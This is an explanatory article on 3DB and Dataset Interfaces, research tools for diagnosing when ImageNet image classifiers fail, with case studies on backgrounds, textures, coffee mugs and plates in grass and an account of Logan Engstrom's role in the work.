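# 3DB and Dataset Interfaces: Logan Engstrom's work on debugging vision models

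## What problem do the two tools address, and what was Engstrom's part in them?

3DB and Dataset Interfaces are research tools for finding the conditions under which an image-recognition model fails. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) renders three-dimensional scenes and varies them, for instance by turning an object or changing the room around it. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses an image generator to make new pictures that resemble an existing photograph collection except in one chosen respect. Logan Engstrom, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-authored both papers with Aleksander Mądry, the MIT professor in whose lab he worked.

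An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "teapot" or "golden retriever". Developers train it by feeding it many photographs that people have already labelled and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. The usual collection for this is ImageNet. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and people labelled each one by hand with one of 1,000 categories. The 2012 edition holds about 1.4 million images. A yearly competition begun in 2010 made ImageNet the standard test of object recognition, and the classifiers in both the 3DB and the Dataset Interfaces experiments were trained on it.

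Researchers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of photographs held back from training for which its top prediction matches the label. Leclerc and colleagues examined ResNet-18, a fairly small network with an accuracy of 69.8%. Its accuracy is 84% on bowls and 40% on drills.

Even the split by category leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know. A score of 40% on drills could mean that drills are hard to recognize in general, or that the classifier does well on a drill lying flat on a bench and badly on nearly every other view. The photographs differ in angle, lighting, distance and background all at once, the labels record none of this, and some combinations hardly occur in the collection. The score is also an average over ImageNet's mix of pictures, and a classifier in a warehouse will be used on a different mix.

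A *distribution shift* is a difference between the images a model learned from and those it meets in use, such as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs is used in a night-time security camera. A *failure mode* is a describable condition under which accuracy drops consistently, such as when a classifier gets most dogs wrong if they are standing in snow. A *counterfactual example* is an image that matches the original dataset except for one specified change, such as a typical dog picture with a beach in place of the lawn. A *confounding shift* is an unintended second change in the test images that could itself explain a drop in accuracy. If all the beach dogs happen to be wet, the drop might come from the sand or from the wet fur, and the test results would not show which.

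### Average case and worst case

Both tools measure a classifier's average accuracy under changes that occur naturally, such as a new background, a different viewpoint or worse light. Much of the research on robustness instead looks for worst-case inputs, called adversarial examples. An attacker often makes one by computing pixel changes for a particular classifier that are too small for a person to notice.

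Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into symbols. Let $f$ be the classifier, and let $x$ be an image with label $y$, drawn from the ordinary distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Let $C$ be a set of changes, such as fog or blur, each with some frequency in the real world. Average-case robustness is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right],$$

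the chance of a correct label after a change picked at random. The adversarial version puts a minimum where the average was:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left(f(x+\delta) = y\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern, tailored to the classifier, that the attacker adds to the image, and $b$ is a small limit on the pattern's size.

The two quantities can differ widely, even for the same classifier and the same kind of change. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested how well classifiers handle the slight tilts and off-centre subjects that can occur in any photograph. They rotated ImageNet pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of the image size. A standard network classified 76% of the untouched pictures correctly, and 63% after a random rotation and shift. When they tried 775 combinations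 of rotation and shift on each picture, and counted the picture as a failure if any one of them produced a wrong label, accuracy was 31%. Adding randomly rotated and shifted pictures to the training data raised that last figure only to 33%.

The 63% figure is the relevant one for predicting how a camera will handle tilted photographs, unless an opponent is likely to choose the tilt, in which case the 31% figure matters.

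Leclerc and colleagues describe their focus as "average-case", though they add that a user could search for worst cases instead by replacing the renderer and the search rule. The expectation in the first formula depends on how common each change is. A tester who samples viewpoints evenly gives an upside-down mug the same weight as an upright one, even though mugs are usually upright. Such a test can still find a weakness, but its overall score is a poor forecast of how many errors the model will make in use.

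### One factor at a time

By 2021 researchers had found a good many failure modes, usually one to a paper and with methods built for that paper.

Tilting a finished photograph is easier than turning the object itself, which Alcorn, Li and colleagues did in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018). They bought roughly 100 three-dimensional computer models, kept the best 30, including school buses, fire trucks and traffic lights, and rendered each one at random positions and angles against a plain background. The classifier they tested was right 83% of the time on ordinary views. Across the whole range of poses, it recognized the median object in about 3% of renderings, and a turn of about 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to make a correct answer wrong. These results show that recognition works only in a narrow range of poses, but the 3% figure doesn't estimate performance on the road, because it includes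 poses rarely seen there, such as buses on their roofs.

A second study that Engstrom co-wrote, *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), tested how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. The researchers cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, including dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the new background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. Both sets of pictures were edited the same way, so damage from the editing should not explain the gap. When the researchers could choose any background, they found one that switched the classifier's answer to the background's class for 87.5% of the objects. More accurate models tended to depend less on backgrounds. Researchers still use cut-and-paste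 images, as in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition that placed cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise.

To test whether vision models rely on texture or shape, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, and showed the results to people and to four networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the network ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time. The bias seems to come largely from the training pictures. When they trained the same network on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, the proportion of shape answers rose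 from 22% to 81%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich degraded ordinary photographs by formula. Their benchmark has 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy file compression. Newer networks made fewer mistakes on the degraded pictures than AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, but they also made fewer on clean ones. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured the extra errors that corruption caused, they found almost no progress.

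In the third of Engstrom's earlier studies, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues asked why classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on a copy of ImageNet's test set than on the original. Other researchers had built the copy from new photographs, following the original recipe as closely as they could. To keep it as easy as the original, they had matched pictures by the share of paid annotators who accepted the label. That share is a noisy measurement when only a few people look at each picture, so a confusing photograph can be included by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each, where some will land heads every time and look rigged. With 40 annotators per picture and a correction for the bias, about 3.6 points of an original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. By this estimate, most of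 the drop came from the way people had picked the pictures, not from a weakness in the classifiers.

Leclerc and colleagues saw two problems with this body of work. First, each analysis needed its own tools, its own expertise and a lot of manual work. Alcorn and colleagues, for instance, built 116 matched pairs of real photographs and renderings, editing the photographs in Photoshop, only to check that their renderings looked real enough. Second, most of the studies varied one factor at a time, so they could all miss a failure that occurs only when two conditions are combined. Combinations are hard to test by hand because there are so many of them. Five factors with ten settings each take 50 tests if a researcher varies them one at a time, but 100,000 to cover every combination.

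3DB is an attempt to let researchers discover failures in a "systematic, automated, and unified way". The user supplies objects and a list of changes, and a single program renders combinations of them and records the classifier's predictions. Dataset Interfaces addresses a limitation of 3DB. As Vendrow and colleagues point out, a 3DB user must first obtain a three-dimensional model of every object of interest, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories. They wanted to request a change in plain words, for any category, without introducing a confounding shift like the one they encountered with pictures of dinner plates.

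### Authorship, publication and Engstrom's aims

3DB has twelve authors, seven at MIT and five at Microsoft Research. Guillaume Leclerc, Hadi Salman and Andrew Ilyas are equal first contributors, and Engstrom is listed fifth. All four people who wrote the backgrounds study are among the twelve, which partly explains why backgrounds appear so early in the 3DB experiments. Dataset Interfaces has four authors, all at MIT. Joshua Vendrow and Saachi Jain are equal first contributors, followed by Engstrom and then Mądry. There are no grounds for crediting any of the views in either paper to Engstrom alone.

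The 3DB paper came out in June 2021, and Leclerc and colleagues presented it as a poster at NeurIPS 2022, a major machine-learning conference. Vendrow and colleagues presented Dataset Interfaces in 2023 at a workshop on data-centric machine learning at ICML, another major conference in the field. The work also became Vendrow's MIT master's thesis, *Dataset Interfaces* (2024), which Mądry supervised.

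Engstrom first studied the worst-case failures of vision models. As undergraduates, he, Ilyas and two friends 3D-printed turtles that a classifier labelled as rifles. The episode gave MIT News' 2019 profile of Engstrom and Ilyas its title, *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?* Engstrom joined Mądry's lab in his third year and stayed on as a graduate student, in a project called "Reliable and Robust Machine Learning", according to *Logan Engstrom*, his page at MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL).

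An undated MIT School of Engineering profile, *Logan Engstrom*, says he aims to make machine learning "more robust and reliable" and AI "more human aligned". It does not define the second phrase, but one plausible reading comes from research that MIT News describes, in which he and Ilyas found that classifiers could identify a cat from patterns too subtle for people to notice. A model that relies on such patterns may score well and still fail where no person would expect it to. Engstrom has since worked on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) estimates how the predictions of a particular trained model would have differed without some of its training examples.

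## How does 3DB find failures, and what did it find?

A 3DB user collects 3D models and environments, chooses what to vary, sets a rule for which combinations to render, loads a classifier, and looks through the results in a dashboard. The user specifies most of these choices in a short configuration file.

### The five steps

Leclerc and colleagues collected 19 3D models of everyday objects, such as mugs, hammers and lemons, covering 16 ImageNet classes. Some came from a public collection made for robotics research, and the team made the rest by scanning objects bought on Amazon. Most of their environments were panoramic photographs that record a very wide range of brightness, so the renderer can use each one as both the backdrop and the light source.

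The user then picks the *controls*, which are transformations with parameters that the user can vary. Each parameter has either a range, such as a zoom factor from 0.7 to 1.3, or a list of options, such as cow, elephant, zebra and crocodile skin. 3DB comes with more than ten types of control. Rendered controls change the scene before the software draws it, for instance by turning the object, moving the camera, changing the light or putting something in front of the object. Post-processor controls change the finished picture and include the noise, blur and fog from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark.

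Rotating a finished picture of a mug tilts the whole frame, including the table, while rotating the mug inside the scene can bring its handle into view and change its shadow without moving the table. Scene changes take more computing time because the software has to draw a new image for each one. According to the *threedb.controls.base_control* page of 3DB's documentation, rebuilding the scene is also slow, so every rendered control needs a function that undoes its change.

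The *search policy* determines which combinations of control settings 3DB renders. A grid search goes through every combination of the listed values. A random search draws a fixed number of combinations, set to 20 in the quick-start guide's sample file. Although the paper describes the process as a "guided search", neither policy uses the classifier's earlier mistakes to choose the next scene. Users who want a search that does this have to write their own policy.

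Image classifiers written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, are easy to load into 3DB. 3DB also accepts object detectors, which mark where each object is in a picture. For other kinds of model, the user writes a small program to score the output.

The dashboard has one panel for the scenes and settings that caused errors, another for the results on each object, and a third for averages over all objects and environments. It can also draw a grid with one control parameter on each axis, coloured by accuracy. The user can fix the remaining parameters with sliders or average over them. Pointing at a cell shows the images used to compute its accuracy, which helps because a low score may have an uninteresting cause, such as a camera position that cuts off half the object.

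### Rendering at scale

A central program called the orchestrator combines the controls into a search space and gets the scenes to render from the policy. It sends them to worker programs, which can run on many machines. Each worker renders its scene, runs the classifier on the image, and returns the image and the prediction. A logging program writes everything to disk, where the dashboard can read it.

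Suppose, as an illustration, that a user wants to try 10 headings (the compass direction the object faces), 5 tilts and 4 zoom levels, in 20 environments, with 16 objects:

$$10 \times 5 \times 4 \times 20 \times 16 = 64{,}000 \text{ renders}.$$

Rendering an image of a detailed environment took about 15 seconds in the 3DB experiments, so one worker would need about 11 days. Leclerc and colleagues reached around 100 images a second in their main experiments by running many workers in parallel. That rate cuts the same job to about 11 minutes, but it implies roughly 1,500 renders running at once, which is a lot of hardware for a small lab.

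3DB's speed rises roughly in proportion to the number of processor cores. But it is capped because the orchestrator runs a separate copy of the search policy for each pairing of object and environment, and Leclerc and colleagues limited how many copies ran at once to save memory. When they replaced the renderers with dummy workers that drew nothing, the orchestrator handled 415 images a second on average.

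Random search with 20 draws for each of the 320 pairings in the illustration would cut the total to 6,400 renders, which would take about a minute at the same rate. Each environment's average score would still be based on 320 images, enough for a rough comparison. But the search would skip at least 180 of the 200 possible combinations of heading, tilt and zoom for each pairing, so it could easily miss a failure confined to one or two of them.

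### Backgrounds and zoom

All the case studies examine one classifier, ResNet-18, whose design dates from 2015. Finding a newer classifier's failures would require running 3DB on it.

For the background study, Leclerc and colleagues downloaded 408 panoramas. Rendering every object in all of them would have taken too much compute, so they placed objects from all 16 classes in 20 of them, at random positions, angles and sizes. Average accuracy in a scene called "gray pier" was a fifth of that in "factory yard". Accuracy varied much more from scene to scene for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball.

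They then rendered a single coffee mug in all 408 environments. Accuracy was highest in environments with tags such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and lowest in those with tags such as "indoor", "city" and "building". Because classifiers tend to use the background as a clue, one might have expected them to recognize mugs best indoors.

Leclerc and colleagues propose clutter as the explanation. They measured each background's complexity by running an edge-detecting filter over it and averaging the brightness of the result. Accuracy tended to be lower on more complex backgrounds. In a blog post, they report the same pattern using a cruder measure, the file size of the compressed background image. Some of the wrong answers suggest that context also matters. The second most common label for the mug was "birdhouse" in a pond scene and "traffic light" in a sidewalk scene, though neither scene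 contained the object named. A pond may make "birdhouse" a more likely guess when the classifier can't recognize the mug.

Clutter is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Each panorama also lights the mug, so changing the environment changes the mug's shading and reflections as well as the background. Open fields tend to have bright, even light, and interiors often don't. Both complexity measures describe only the background. A tester could separate the effects of clutter and lighting by keeping the light fixed and changing only the background.

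The zoom study is the paper's main example of a failure that depends on two factors together. Leclerc and colleagues varied the zoom and background for the orange, averaging over random poses. The classifier was highly accurate at 2x zoom in general but failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene. A tester would see this failure only by measuring accuracy separately for each pairing of zoom and background. If a test instead averaged over 20 equally weighted environments, total failure in one would lower the average for 2x zoom by at most five percentage points, which would give the tester little reason to investigate.

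It is harder to judge how much such a cell matters in practice. The paper doesn't explain why the classifier does badly on this combination of scene and zoom, and a search over many cells will turn up some odd ones. A tester would want to repeat the test with other oranges and other mountain scenes before calling this a general weakness of the classifier.

### Texture and pose

Geirhos and colleagues tested for texture bias with style transfer, which repaints the background along with the object. With 3DB, Leclerc and colleagues could change the object's material without changing the rest of the scene. They gave eight objects seven animal skins each, such as cow and zebra, for 56 combinations, though a footnote in the paper lists ten objects. They rendered each combination in a virtual copy of a studio room, in many poses and from many camera positions.

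Replacing the original surface with any of the skins cut accuracy by 90–95% on images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the change. Some drop was certain, because accuracy on images chosen for being correct can only fall, but the selection doesn't explain a drop this large. It shows that the classifier could rarely recognise objects without their normal surface.

The wrong answers give mixed evidence about whether the classifier was relying on the new texture. Overall, its predictions matched the texture more often than the object. In the mug renderings that Leclerc and colleagues describe in their blog post, the classifier regularly labeled a zebra-skinned mug "zebra". It sometimes labeled a crocodile-skinned mug as a turtle or another reptile, and sometimes as something unrelated, such as a trash can. For the pitcher, however, Leclerc and colleagues report that the most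 common label across all the skins was "vase", which has a similar shape. They suggest that vases in ImageNet have such varied surfaces that the classifier had to learn their shape, but they did not test this.

Pose mattered as well. As one would expect, accuracy on the tennis ball and the baseball hardly depended on how they were turned, while accuracy on the drill varied widely. This agrees with what Alcorn and colleagues had found with their rendered buses and fire trucks. 3DB adds a way to see which parts of an object go with success. Along with each image, the software can save a map that links every pixel to a place on the object's surface. Leclerc and colleagues combined these maps with the classifier's answers to colour the object itself. For a point $p$ on the surface, the colour shows

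$$A(p) = \frac{\sum_i v_i(p)\, c_i}{\sum_i v_i(p)},$$

where $v_i(p)$ is 1 if the point is visible in rendering $i$ and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is 1 if the classifier got that rendering right. In words, it is the accuracy over all the images in which that point can be seen.

The heatmap shows which views are hard for the classifier, but the tester still has to work out why. A high value on one part of the object does not mean that the classifier uses that part, because neighbouring points come into view together and some parts are visible only when others are not.

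### The coffee mug

The mug study follows up on one of these heatmaps and is the clearest example of how Leclerc and colleagues intended people to use 3DB. In their blog post, they report that accuracy was lower when the side opposite the handle was visible, higher when the bottom rim was visible, and lowest when the inside was visible. In the sample code for the heatmap, they counted both "cup" and "coffee mug" as correct.

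They checked some of these results against real photographs from ImageNet. The side of a mug opposite the handle is visible only when the handle is not, and the classifier performed poorly on photographs of mugs whose handles were out of view. It also did worse on photographs taken from higher angles, which fits the result for the bottom rim.

That left the drop in accuracy when the camera could see inside the mug. A camera in that position is looking down, so the high angle could explain at least part of the drop. Leclerc and colleagues also suspected that the classifier might have learned to treat the coffee as part of what makes something a coffee mug. They had noticed that in ImageNet's pictures of coffee mugs in everyday settings, the mugs usually had coffee in them.

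To test this, Leclerc and colleagues wrote a new control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. They then ran a grid search in the virtual studio over mixtures and over viewpoints that show the inside of the mug. The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. Adding water shifted its predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One author went from the idea to these results in less than a day.

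The 20.7% figure would probably fall further with more mixtures in the grid, because a viewpoint counts as unstable if even one mixture changes the label. This makes it more like the worst-case scores in Engstrom's rotation study than an average error rate. Some of the label changes are also mild, since "cup" is a reasonable answer for a mug of milk. A label that stays the same across mixtures may also be wrong every time, which is a real possibility here because the classifier recognized the mug in only 13.4% of renderings on a plain white background. The shift in labels as the liquid changes is better evidence for the hypothesis than the 20.7% figure, because the labels shift in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

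The experiment supports a stronger conclusion than the heatmap does. Real photographs of mugs with and without coffee could differ in other ways. For example, the mugs with coffee might sit on café tables more often. In the rendered scene, the mug, camera, lamps and room stay the same while the liquid changes. If the label changes too, the cause must be the liquid, including its effect on the light inside the mug.

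This finding is causal, but it has been shown only for this mug in this studio. The effect may differ between viewpoints, which is why Leclerc and colleagues repeated the comparison at many of them. The finding does not show how much of the low accuracy in the original heatmap came from the mug's contents and how much from the high camera angle. Comparing high and low views of the mug with the inside hidden, for instance under a lid, would test that directly. The finding also does not establish why the contents affect the classifier. Coffee in the training photographs is the likely reason, but confirming that would require training a second classifier on pictures of mugs with more varied contents.

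### Limits and extensions

Leclerc and colleagues state two limitations in the 2022 version of their paper. The first is the need for high-quality 3D models. Someone has to build these by hand or reconstruct them from photographs of a real object, and reconstruction has trouble with shiny surfaces. Leclerc and colleagues note in the 2021 version that it can't measure how metallic or reflective a material is. It also tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. Because of these problems, they adjusted the surfaces of some of their own models by hand. To help new users, they offer a starter kit with 3D models, environments and replacement textures.

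The other limitation is that the experiments mostly place a single object against a background. Real scenes are more crowded. For example, a mug in a kitchen may stand behind a kettle, next to two other mugs. 3DB can handle several objects, and the user can specify in code where they stand relative to one another, but Leclerc and colleagues left such scenes for later work.

Users can replace nearly every part of 3DB. Leclerc and colleagues demonstrate a control that covers part of the object and another that simulates daylight at different hours. The daylight control would help with the doubt about the background study, since it changes the light without changing the place. 3DB can also save the distance from the camera to each pixel and the outline of each object, so it can be used to test models that estimate depth or divide a picture into regions. The default renderer is Blender, an open-source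 graphics program. Users who need more accurate light could switch to Mitsuba, a research renderer, and those who need images in real time could use a game-style engine, though the pictures would be less realistic.

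## How does a dataset interface test one change at a time?

A *dataset interface* is any procedure that takes a dataset and a requested shift and returns images of one of the dataset's classes under that shift. It is meant to supply counterfactual examples, such as dogs typical of ImageNet but shown on a beach. Vendrow and colleagues apply the term to existing methods as well as their own.

Dataset Interfaces sets three criteria for making test images. The images should show the requested shift. They should also show the object as it appears in the dataset, so if the dataset has only a few breeds of dog, the images should show those breeds. And the procedure has to be quick enough to cover many classes and shifts. The second criterion is easy to overlook because a good photograph of a dog on a beach can still show a breed that isn't in the dataset.

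### Cameras, search engines and class names

Taking new photographs gives a tester a lot of control. For example, they can photograph the same dog on a lawn and on a beach. But this is slow and expensive, and for some classes, such as polar bears, it may be impossible.

Searching for existing pictures is much faster. Vendrow and colleagues tried Bing and a tool that searches LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images from the web. A search can only find pictures that already exist, and the results for plates in unusual places often lacked either the plate or the place. Search results can also differ from the dataset in unintended ways. Almost all of Bing's pictures of "a plate with utensils" showed empty plates, while plates in ImageNet usually have food on them.

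3D rendering, as in 3DB, requires a 3D model of every object. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark *CNS-Bench* builds on ImageNet*, add that some conditions, such as snow, are very hard to render with traditional software.

The remaining option is an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, a publicly available program that makes pictures from written descriptions. It can produce rare combinations quickly and needs no 3D models. The simplest approach is to ask for the class by name, as in "a photo of a dog on the beach". But the generator learned the word "dog" from its own training pictures, which may show different kinds of dog than ImageNet does. Vendrow and colleagues could see the mismatch in some classes, for instance in the subspecies of wolf or the columns of arch bridges.

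Newer generators may not have fixed this. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025 by training classifiers only on generated pictures of 200 ImageNet classes, then testing the classifiers on real ImageNet photographs. With class names as prompts, accuracy tended to fall as the generators got newer, even though newer generators follow instructions better. They found that the newer models produce a narrower range of pictures, chosen more for looks than for variety. The experiment concerns training data, so it is only indirect evidence about test images, but a test set of polished, similar-looking dogs would also introduce a confounding shift.

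### Learning a word for each class

Vendrow and colleagues solved this by giving the generator a new word for each class, learned from the dataset's own photographs. They used Textual Inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced in *An Image is Worth One Word*. The method was meant for personal pictures. For example, it can learn a word for someone's cat from three to five photographs, and the owner can then use that word to request a painting of that cat. Vendrow and colleagues applied it to the training photographs of a whole class.

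A dataset interface makes pictures with Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt. To train such a program, developers add noise to captioned pictures and adjust the network until it predicts the added noise well. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. A text encoder then combines these vectors into a signal that guides the noise removal.

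Textual Inversion adds one token to this vocabulary. For the dog class, it works as follows:

1. Create an artificial word, $S_{\text{dog}}$, and give it a starting vector, usually that of an ordinary word such as "dog".
2. Take a training photograph of a dog and pair it with a prompt such as "a photo of a $S_{\text{dog}}$".
3. Add random noise to the photograph and let the generator predict the noise.
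4. Adjust the vector for $S_{\text{dog}}$ slightly so that the prediction improves, leaving the rest of the generator unchanged.
5. Repeat. Vendrow and colleagues used 3,000 of these optimisation steps for each token.

In symbols, the method looks for

$$v_c = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,p,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\, t,\, h_v(p)\big)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

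Here $v_c$ is the learned vector for class $c$, and $v$ is any candidate for it. The photograph $x$ comes from the training images of that class. The prompt $p$ contains the new word, so the text encoder's output for it, $h_v(p)$, depends on $v$. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each picture, so $z_t$ is the compressed photograph with noise added, and $t$ sets how much. The noise $\epsilon$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of it. The generator's internal numbers, $\theta$, stay fixed. The double bars with the small 2s give the squared size of the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over photographs, prompts, noise samples and noise levels.

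Textual Inversion minimises the same noise-prediction error that developers minimise when they first train the generator, but it adjusts only the vector $v$ and leaves the generator's parameters $\theta$ fixed. The vector that best helps the network predict noise in ImageNet's plate photographs will tend to encode what those photographs have in common, including the food. Because the generator hasn't changed, "on the beach" means what it did before, so a tester can write "a photo of a $S_{\text{dog}}$ on the beach". DreamBooth, an alternative method, retrains the whole generator. It can capture a concept more fully, but it may damage others that the generator had already learned.

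Applying this method to ImageNet produced ImageNet*, a dataset interface with 1,000 learned class tokens. Anyone can download the tokens, so testing a new shift takes only a new prompt. Vendrow and colleagues give the example of a golden retriever wearing a hat. They also made tokens for a collection of aircraft photographs. A class name such as "E-170" could easily confuse a generator, so they started each of these tokens from the word "airplane".

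Dünkel and colleagues measured how much the tokens help, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 recognised 68% of the pictures made from class names and 74% of those made with tokens. FID, a standard measure of the distance between the generated pictures and real ImageNet photographs, fell from 33.8 to 27.1, so the tokens reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it.

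A dataset interface isolates a change less strictly than 3DB does. In a rendered scene, a user can replace the coffee in a mug and leave every other object where it was. With ImageNet*, the ordinary dogs and the beach dogs are separate sets of pictures, and only the typical dog should stay the same, so a tester has to compare averages over many images. Later projects have tried to keep more of each picture fixed. Dünkel and colleagues trained small add-ons to the generator that work like a slider for snow or fog, and switched them off for the first quarter of the noise-removal steps to preserve the scene's layout. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, edited some of their generated aerial pictures, telling the model to change one attribute, such as the season, and preserve the others.

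### Filtering out failed pictures

Given a request for a dog on the beach, a generator may produce a beach without a dog, or a dog on a carpet. Vendrow and colleagues remove such pictures with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture and a sentence into vectors, and the *CLIP similarity* measures how well the picture matches the sentence.

CLIP scores each picture against two captions. For a dog on the beach, the captions are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo on the beach", and the picture must pass a separate threshold for each. The first caption uses the ordinary class name because the learned token is in Stable Diffusion's vocabulary but not CLIP's.

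For the object, the threshold comes from real photographs. Vendrow and colleagues scored every ImageNet validation image of the class against a caption such as "a photo of a dog" and set the threshold at the 20th percentile. A generated dog thus has to score higher than about a fifth of the real ImageNet dogs, which would fail the same test. The threshold is lower for classes whose names describe their photographs badly, because the real photographs get low scores too.

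ImageNet has no comparable set of beach photographs for each class, so Vendrow and colleagues had to set the shift threshold by eye. They ranked the generated pictures by their score for the shift caption and looked at a few around each of several percentiles. They then chose the lowest percentile at which all the pictures they checked showed the shift. The threshold therefore depends on a few pictures and on what the viewer counts as, say, fog.

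A filter can also bias the test by discarding pictures that are valid but hard to recognise. Dünkel and colleagues checked this on hand-labelled generated pictures. A filter based only on CLIP's caption scores removed 90% of the pictures that no longer showed the right class, but it also removed 36% of the good ones. Many of those were hard to recognise, so the classifier's accuracy seemed to drop less than it did on the hand-labelled set. They reduced the share of good pictures lost to 12% by also comparing each picture with its unshifted version. Their thresholds were set differently from those of Vendrow and colleagues, so the 36% can't be applied directly to ImageNet*, but the same bias could make its shifts look less harmful than they are.

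### Plates in the grass

Without a dataset-specific token, a test on generated images can mislead, as the plate example shows. Vendrow and colleagues wanted to know how well an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 recognises plates in grass. They first prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a plate in the grass", and the classifier recognised 2% of the resulting images, which seemed to suggest that grass backgrounds greatly reduce its accuracy on plates.

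Vendrow and colleagues then made the pictures with ImageNet*, and accuracy fell only from 90% on ordinary plates to 75% on plates in grass. The drop was smaller because fewer of these plates were empty. Almost all the plates that Stable Diffusion generated from the class name were empty, even when the prompt didn't mention grass. So they used ImageNet* to make empty plates, and accuracy dropped to 6%.

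| Test pictures | How they were made | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plates | ImageNet* | 90% |
| Plates in grass | ImageNet* | 75% |
| Empty plates | ImageNet* | 6% |
| Plates in grass, nearly all empty | Class name in Stable Diffusion | 2% |

The classifier's 2% accuracy came mainly from the plates being empty. Placing the ImageNet* plates in grass lowered accuracy by 15 points, while using empty plates in ordinary settings lowered it by 84, which is nearly enough to explain the whole failure. Grass is still a weakness, but a much smaller one than it appeared in the first test.

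The last row comes from a different source than the others, so it could differ from them in more than food and grass. An ImageNet* set of empty plates in grass would make the comparison cleaner. As a further check that emptiness was the cause, Vendrow and colleagues photographed real plates in all four combinations, with and without food, on a table and in grass, and ran the classifier on the pictures. A few photographs aren't enough to estimate an accuracy rate, but they don't depend on how the generator depicts an empty plate.

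"Emptiness" may be too simple a description, because accuracy also fell sharply on ImageNet* pictures of a plate with blueberries. Perhaps the classifier learned to recognise a plate partly by the kind of meal usually served on it. A tester could check this by trying a range of foods.

The classifier also did badly on the plates Stable Diffusion generated from the class name, whatever shift the prompt requested. A quick test with the plain prompt, "a photo of a plate", before adding the grass will therefore show that something other than the grass is wrong, though not what it is.

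A developer who believed the 2% figure might try to fix the classifier by collecting photographs of dinners on lawns, when the training set needs photographs of empty plates. Panev and colleagues show how much the right images can help. They found that programs for spotting vehicles in aerial photographs did poorly in some scenes, including urban and industrial ones. When they added roughly 2,000 real images of one of these scene types to training sets of about 28,000 to 147,000 images, a standard detection score rose by up to 13%.

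### Twenty-three shifts

Once the class tokens exist, the same test can run on every class. Vendrow and colleagues used ImageNet* to build a benchmark of 23 shifts, with 50 pictures of each of the 1,000 classes in each shift, or 1.15 million pictures before filtering. Six shifts change the setting, to places such as grass, a beach or a forest, and three change the weather to snow, rain or fog. Four change the lighting to bright sunlight, dusk, night or a studio. Five change the object's colour, two add a person or a flower, and three turn the picture into an oil painting, a pencil sketch or embroidery.

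They tested a wide range of ImageNet classifiers on these pictures. Filtering leaves more pictures for some classes than for others, so they averaged accuracy class by class and left out any class with fewer than five pictures remaining. They then compared the result with accuracy on unshifted ImageNet* pictures of the same classes. If the comparison had included other classes, a shift could have looked harmless just because the hard classes had dropped out.

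Two numbers summarise each shift. The *absolute impact* is the average drop in accuracy across the tested models. The *ID/OOD slope* (in-distribution/out-of-distribution) is the slope of the best-fitting line when each model's accuracy under the shift is plotted against its accuracy on unshifted images. It measures how much shifted accuracy rises, across models, for each point gained in unshifted accuracy.

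Two hypothetical models score 70% and 80% on the base images, and 50% and 58% under one shift. They lose 20 and 22 points, so the absolute impact is 21 points. The second model's lead shrinks from 10 points to 8, so the slope is 0.8. Under another shift, the same models score 53% and 55%. The drops are 17 and 25 points, so the impact is again 21, but the slope is only 0.2. Choosing the better model therefore gains 8 points under the first shift but only 2 under the second. Even at a slope of 0.8, the gap between base and shifted accuracy widens as models improve, since it narrows only when the slope is above 1.

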